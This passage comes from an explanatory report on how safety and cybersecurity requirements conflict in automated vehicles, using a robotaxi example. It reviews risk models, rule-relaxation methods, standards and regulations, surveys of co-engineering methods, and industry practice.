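The highest figure is nearly 500 times the lowest, although the separate probabilities are the same. Li and colleagues had no data on faults and attacks that occurred together in the same component, so they couldn't measure the correlation.

The correlation between failures can also change which measure looks best. If the failures are independent, halving the chance of either a successful attack or a hardware fault halves the chance that both occur. If they are as closely linked as possible, halving the hardware risk still halves that chance, but reducing the attack risk from 44% to 22% makes no difference. In simulations by Li and colleagues, earlier patches similarly helped less when the link was strong.

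Li and colleagues took their attack data from a hacking contest in which 48 teams attacked 16 driver-assistance units over 72 hours. The organisers recorded 161,559 attacks in the first 56 hours, and no team succeeded. Li and colleagues fitted the attack rate to these data but had to assume the chance of success, which they set at 3 in 100,000 for an initial attack.

That figure seems too high for the contest. If each recorded attack had independently had this chance of success, we would expect nearly five to succeed, and the chance of none succeeding would be less than 1%. The figure may still be too low for attackers who have months to prepare. The fitted attack rate is also hard to interpret. It adds up to only about 2,700 attacks in 56 hours, with no explanation of why this differs from the recorded total.

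The model also differs from the braking example because it calculates the chance that a component suffers both a fault and a successful attack, whereas either one can make the taxi crash. With the figures above, the chance of at least one of the two is about 44% whatever the correlation, because attacks are so much more likely than faults. Engineers could run the model on two designs to help compare them, but they would still need a credible attack rate.

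Numbers are most useful here for finding the point at which the better choice changes. If the same choice is better whether attackers succeed once a year or ten times, the team doesn't need to know which it will be.

### Relaxing rules while driving

The taxi could also choose between conflicting requirements while driving. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) presents a method for vehicles that would otherwise freeze because no manoeuvre satisfies every rule. The method expresses the rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which measures how far a manoeuvre satisfies or violates each one. For example, if a car must stay 2 metres from a cyclist and passes at 1.5 metres, it violates the rule by 0.5 metres.

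Engineers first divide the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. The software then works in two stages:

- It finds the smallest total violation of the negotiable rules that makes some manoeuvre possible.
- It allows slightly larger violations and estimates the risk to each road user from the probability of a collision, its severity and the person's vulnerability. It discards any manoeuvre if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

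In one simulation, a car waits at a red light while another approaches out of control from behind. Moving slightly into an emergency lane is the smallest violation, but it leaves a high risk of collision, so the second stage makes the car accelerate farther into the lane. In the other simulation, the car has a pedestrian in front of it and an ambulance behind.

Engineers could use the same comparison of risks for conflicts between safety and security when designing the vehicle. In the braking table, braking immediately at 4 m/s² is slightly better for the pedestrian than waiting for the timeout and no worse for the car behind. Engineers who cared only about these two collisions could therefore rule out waiting.

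Relaxing security rules on the road is harder. A car can break a distance rule slightly, by driving half a metre too close to a cyclist, but a message authentication code (MAC) with 20 of its 24 bits correct is invalid. The software would have to keep the check and restrict its response to the message, for example with limited braking. An attacker could also create a situation that makes relaxing the security rule seem the least harmful choice. Wu and Lyu estimate collision risk by adding random variations to other road users' predicted movements, which doesn't represent someone trying to deceive the car.

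The result also depends on which rules count as negotiable. In both simulations, the only non-negotiable rule was to stay within the drivable area, so keeping a safe distance from people was negotiable. Wu and Lyu list faster calculation as future work. Speed would matter for a brake controller that has only milliseconds to respond.

### What standards and regulations require

The main standards and regulations require manufacturers to consider both safety and security, but their provisions on the relationship between them don't say that one always takes priority:

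- ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 each require organisations to identify how safety and cybersecurity interact and to set up communication between the teams, according to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues. Skoglund and colleagues found little guidance on how to turn this into a working process and call for an established procedure for trade-offs.
- ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, covers both subjects but contains no binding requirements. ISO developed it into ISO/TS 5083. This technical specification is also voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it, so it can't impose a legal priority by itself.
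- UN Regulation 155 defines a cybersecurity management system as a "systematic risk-based approach" (UNECE). The manufacturer has to deal with the risks it identifies, but the regulation doesn't say what to do if a security measure delays braking.
- UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires compliance with Regulation 155 and consideration of cyber-attacks that affect the vehicle's safety, as Sabaliauskaite and colleagues explain.
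- The new UN regulation on automated driving systems is number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, using a safety case (a structured argument supported by evidence) and a safety management system, as described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).
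- Regulation (EU) 2026/481 mainly concerns automated valet parking, for which the European Commission lifted the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type a year. Its articles and recitals contain no rule for choosing between safety and security.

The law limits how far manufacturers can trade safety against security. Where both UN regulations apply, the taxi must not pose an unreasonable risk, and its manufacturer must protect it against identified threats. A brake controller that rejects too many genuine requests could fail to meet Regulation 185, while one that obeys forged requests could fail to meet both. Lawmakers can also set more detailed limits for a particular conflict, as the EU did for repair access.

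Regulation 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the representative of Japan, who helped lead the work on it (GlobalAutoRegs meeting report). The manufacturer would therefore have to justify the vehicle's response to a failed MAC in the safety case and check that response against experience on the road. Draft guidance would also require the manufacturer to report any cybersecurity threat it identifies to a safety-relevant control unit, even if no attack has succeeded (GlobalAutoRegs). If it identified a new way to block braking messages, it might have to report the threat and reconsider a risk it had previously accepted.

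Separate assessments can still miss the conflict. A safety assessor might confirm that the taxi brakes for every emergency request, while a security assessor confirms that it discards every message with a failed MAC. If each tests only their own requirement, neither will test a genuine request with a failed MAC. Skoglund and colleagues conclude that independent assessments can't establish whether a manufacturer has handled such interactions adequately. They also find little practical guidance on assessing safety and security together.

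## How well do the methods work in real projects?

Few researchers have tested whether methods for developing safety and security together find or resolve conflicts in real vehicles. Most evidence comes from surveys of published methods, with a few case studies and interviews.

*Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*, a 2020 survey by Kavallieratos and colleagues, reviewed 68 methods published over about 20 years. Of these, 16 addressed conflict resolution, 3 did so in part, and the 49 mentioned earlier did not. The number that resolve conflicts may be lower, because the survey assessed whether a method helps engineers identify and study conflicts, so the 16 could include methods that find conflicts but don't resolve them.

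The survey also shows why companies might hesitate to use these methods. Only 20 of the 68 methods had full software tool support, and only 20 took account of safety and security standards. Few of the papers included an evaluation of their method. Kavallieratos and colleagues called for research on the methods' correctness, completeness and effectiveness so that they could be compared.

Little had changed by 2024, when Sun and colleagues reviewed 19 methods for industrial systems. They marked six as addressing antagonism between safety and security, but wrote that three of these only claim to help with contradictions. Only two of the 19 propose measures for dealing with contradictions. One of these, an extension of STPA-SafeSec, is supported by a single case study, which used the Tennessee Eastman model of a chemical plant.

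Six out of 19 is a slightly higher share than in 2020, but this isn't evidence of progress, because the 2024 survey included only methods that deal with reinforcement or antagonism and left out many that the earlier survey would have counted. According to the 2024 survey, one method solves the problem of identifying contradictions systematically. That method, the one with the 35 factory requirements described earlier, has some of the same authors as the survey.

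Kolb and colleagues compared 14 modelling methods and found no large case studies of joint safety and security analysis, according to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues.

### Which effects researchers study

*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a systematic review from ETH Zurich, covers 213 publications on how safety and security affect each other. The number of publications has risen sharply, but researchers study security's influence on safety much more often than the reverse. They also concentrate on how one property harms the other and rarely analyse how it could help.

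The methods in the 2020 survey show a similar imbalance between the two fields. Thirty are mainly for ensuring safety, six are mainly for ensuring security, and 32 are for both. *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024) likewise describes most co-engineering work as focused on safety.

Several of the taxi's conflicts start with a safety measure. Thieves can use the crash signal that unlocks the doors to get in, and attackers can use the emergency stop to block a road. Engineers who ask only how an attack could cause an accident may not notice that a safety function makes theft easier. Those who look only for harm may overlook a measure that serves both safety and security.

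Sun and colleagues, who write that researchers study antagonism only sporadically, seem to contradict the ETH review because the two reviews count different things. The ETH review groups antagonism with impairment, where one property damages the other. A paper about hackers causing a crash could count as impairment without containing two opposing requirements. So there may be plenty of research on how attacks endanger people but little on requirement conflicts.

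### One component developed under two standards

The most relevant automotive case study is *In Search of Synergies in a Multi-Concern Development Lifecycle* (Skoglund, Warg and Sangchoolie, 2018). It applied ISO 26262 and the first working draft of ISO/SAE 21434 at the same time to a positioning component for automated vehicles. The component combines satellite navigation, correction data from the internet, motion sensors and wheel measurements.

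The researchers placed the component in a hypothetical motorway autopilot. Their safety goal was that the autopilot switch on only on certified roads, and in the HARA they gave this goal the strictest level, D. In the TARA, they derived a security goal that refers directly to the safety goal, because an attacker who falsified the position could make the autopilot switch on in the wrong place.

They had hoped to find work that would satisfy both standards at once. In the design phases they found little:

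- The analyses and requirements overlapped only slightly, and doing them together saved no labour.
- Encryption was the only protective measure they found that served both purposes.
- The main benefit was completeness. Working in parallel exposed the link between the two goals early, when a redesign would still be cheap.

Safety and security engineers could share much more of the work in testing. Both standards require many tests of general quality, such as checks that a component meets its specification, copes with heavy load and responds on time. Engineers can use the same simulations, hardware test benches and test vehicles for both. They can also adapt fault-injection techniques to inject attacks. Tests of particular protective mechanisms overlap less, partly because penetration testing needs security expertise.

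Shared test equipment could also cover cases that separate assessments miss, such as a genuine emergency braking request that arrives just after the taxi's brake controller loses its session key.

However, the case study provides little evidence about how often requirements conflict. Skoglund and colleagues left out trade-off analysis, which would have examined how safety and security affect each other. They also drew most of their conclusions from modelling the development process, without special co-engineering methods.

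The published goals suggest where a conflict might have been. In its safe state, the autopilot is off and a human is in control. If it enters that state whenever it can't confirm its position, an attacker who jams the satellite signal can force the driver to take over on a motorway. Stronger integrity checks would make the autopilot less likely to use a false position but might make this attack easier.

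### What companies do

A 2018 survey of the European car industry by Huber and colleagues, as summarised by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, concluded that most organisations did not actively consider how safety and security requirements depend on each other. The eight interviewees worked mainly for automotive companies. Two said their companies considered both safety and security from the beginning, while the other six said theirs treated security as an afterthought or didn't consider it at all. None reported a joint risk assessment.

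Only one interviewee described a way of settling conflicts, which was to assess the risks and prioritize the requirement with the more severe consequences. Others struggled with the more basic task of tracing requirements through a large, complex body of documents and a mix of tools, some built in-house. A method that needs a complete, current model of the vehicle is hard to introduce under those conditions.

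These findings come from only eight people, interviewed in 2017, before ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155. Most were safety managers or led safety teams, and security engineers might have described the same companies differently. Some interviewees said they dealt with security only if a customer asked for it, which a manufacturer subject to the regulation can no longer do. But a company can comply with both standards and still keep its safety analysis (HARA) separate from its security analysis (TARA). In 2025 Arnaboldi and colleagues wrote that teams often do this.

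Companies have tried some of the methods. Fraunhofer IEM's *Analysis of the interaction between security and safety measures* describes a project with BMW that began with expert interviews and produced a software prototype. The prototype uses models of the architecture and requirements to calculate critical error paths and dangerous combinations of attacks. The project shows industrial interest, but its description gives no figures for conflicts found or hours saved.

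A larger European project tested planned exchanges between safety and security teams, which *AQUAS* (Favaro, Mazzini and colleagues, 2018) calls "interaction points". According to CORDIS, the EU's research results service, the project partners tried the approach in their use cases. They also helped revise IEC 61508, a general safety standard, so that hazard analysis has to consider cybersecurity. The use cases covered air traffic management, medical devices, rail carriages, industrial drives and space computers, so none shows how well the approach works for a car.

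### One analysis or two?

Researchers disagree about whether safety and security engineers should share an analysis. Kavallieratos and colleagues call a method unified if it follows one process for both safety and security, and integrated if it links two separate processes. Their survey covers 31 unified methods and 37 integrated ones.

Unified methods reportedly tend to produce fewer conflicts. This is plausible, because people who work from one model and one list of assumptions are less likely to write incompatible requirements. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues describe work by Apvrille and Li that assumes one person or team is responsible for the initial design, which makes requirements fairly easy to harmonise. They think this approach suits smaller systems better than vehicles.

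The argument for linked analyses is that they examine safety and security more thoroughly than a unified method does. According to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, Eames and Moffett argued in 1999 that unifying the techniques is inappropriate in most situations. Separate analyses let specialists keep their own techniques without retraining. A unified method may also give engineers a shallower understanding of the system, so they miss risks in both fields.

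A process that links the safety and security analyses can still miss problems. In the cross-check described in *SaSeVAL* (2021), security experts pick out the damage scenarios they assume are relevant to safety, then compare them with the safety team's hazards. This would catch a forged braking message, but a slow authentication check might be left out because it is a side effect of a defence rather than a damage scenario.

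A method that reports fewer conflicts isn't necessarily better, because it may miss more real ones. Suppose the taxi's design contains 20 conflicts. A unified analysis reports 8, all of them real. Two linked analyses report 15, of which 10 are real and 5 arise only because the teams made different assumptions. The unified analysis has missed 12 real conflicts, and the linked analyses have missed 10.

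One of the few direct comparisons is a study cited by Sun and colleagues. It found that UFoI-E, a unified method that traces uncontrolled flows of energy and information, was about as complete as methods based on STPA and took similar effort. Sun and colleagues classify the STPA-based methods as integrated, meaning that they merge existing safety and security techniques, whereas Kavallieratos and colleagues use the word for separate but linked processes. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether separate safety and security teams do better than a single combined team.

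Linked analyses are probably more realistic for a vehicle with many suppliers, because no single team is likely to know both the timing of the brake controller and the latest attacks on its cryptographic chip. A small team designing one component could reasonably choose a unified analysis.

### Do the conflicts come from the vehicle or from the teams?

A sceptic might say that many reported conflicts come from separate teams that talk too late, and that the vehicle itself would allow both requirements. One way to test this is to imagine that a single team, expert in both fields, had designed the taxi from the start. These are judgements about which of the conflicts discussed so far would remain:

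| Conflict | With one expert team from the start |
|---|---|
| A dismantler's command can fire the airbags at a red light | Largely disappears: the team uses a secret key and checks that the seats are empty |
| Authentication makes braking messages late | Disappears if the team chooses fast enough hardware |
| The brakes ignore demands while software loads | Disappears if an attacker can't fake the signal that the taxi is parked |
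| Urgent patches have to wait for revalidation | Shrinks, but revalidation still takes time |
| Doors unlock on a crash signal | Shrinks, but the signal can still be false |
| The taxi stops when it can't tell whether driving is safe | Remains, because an attacker can create the doubt |

The sceptic is right about the first three conflicts. The others remain because checking takes time or because the taxi has to act on uncertain evidence, and better coordination can't change either. But the table doesn't show what share of all conflicts comes from poor coordination. Well-known conflicts are probably harder to remove than those that engineers settle quickly and never publish.

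Some published lists of conflicts support the sceptic. Amorim, Schneider and colleagues name five issues where they consider safety and security "intrinsically in conflict". One is that safety engineers can rely on the user to help, while security engineers distrust the user. But the taxi can let a passenger use the inside door handle and still reject commands that the same passenger sends through the diagnostic port. Another is that a safe system ideally never changes after release, while a secure one needs constant updates. As with the taxi's patches, these needs conflict only if revalidation is too slow.

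Earlier meetings can't settle everything, either. Two of the engineers in the 2018 survey pointed out that some of the necessary knowledge becomes available only late in development, or only at a supplier. For example, the taxi's manufacturer can't calculate the exact authentication delay before it has chosen a chip. It can set a maximum delay in advance, but may later find that no affordable chip meets it.

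A conflict discovered late can also seem more fundamental than it is. A second wire to the brake controller might meet both requirements, but once the factory has ordered its tools, adding the wire may cost so much that managers think they must choose between safety and security.

### What data would decide it?

A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give many teams the same vehicle design and randomly assign each team to use separate analyses with a late exchange, linked analyses with early exchanges, or one unified analysis. Independent experts would then look for conflicts in the finished designs, including ones no team had reported.

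If a conflict appeared in nearly every group, it would probably come from the vehicle or its task. If it appeared mainly in groups whose teams exchanged information late, poor coordination would be the more likely cause. The researchers would also need to record working hours, since a method that finds one more conflict but takes twice as many hours may not be worthwhile.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose late exchanges leave an average of six unresolved conflicts and early exchanges leave four, with a standard deviation of three between teams. Researchers would need about 35 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies could spare that many engineers. Students could take part instead, but they might miss conflicts that experienced engineers would notice at once.

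Studying project records would be cheaper. Manufacturers already document design changes, so for each conflict they could record when someone found it, which assumption or physical limit caused it, and how much the change cost. They could also record whether the information needed to find it had existed earlier, and who had it. If most late conflicts depended on facts the other team had known for months, the sceptic would have a strong case.

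EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, ran a project to find indicators of how security improves or harms safety, and to identify the main factors behind those effects. The project held its final event in December 2025. Car makers could adapt such indicators, but they would also need to measure how safety affects security, for example by counting how often a new safety function forces the security team to repeat its threat analysis.
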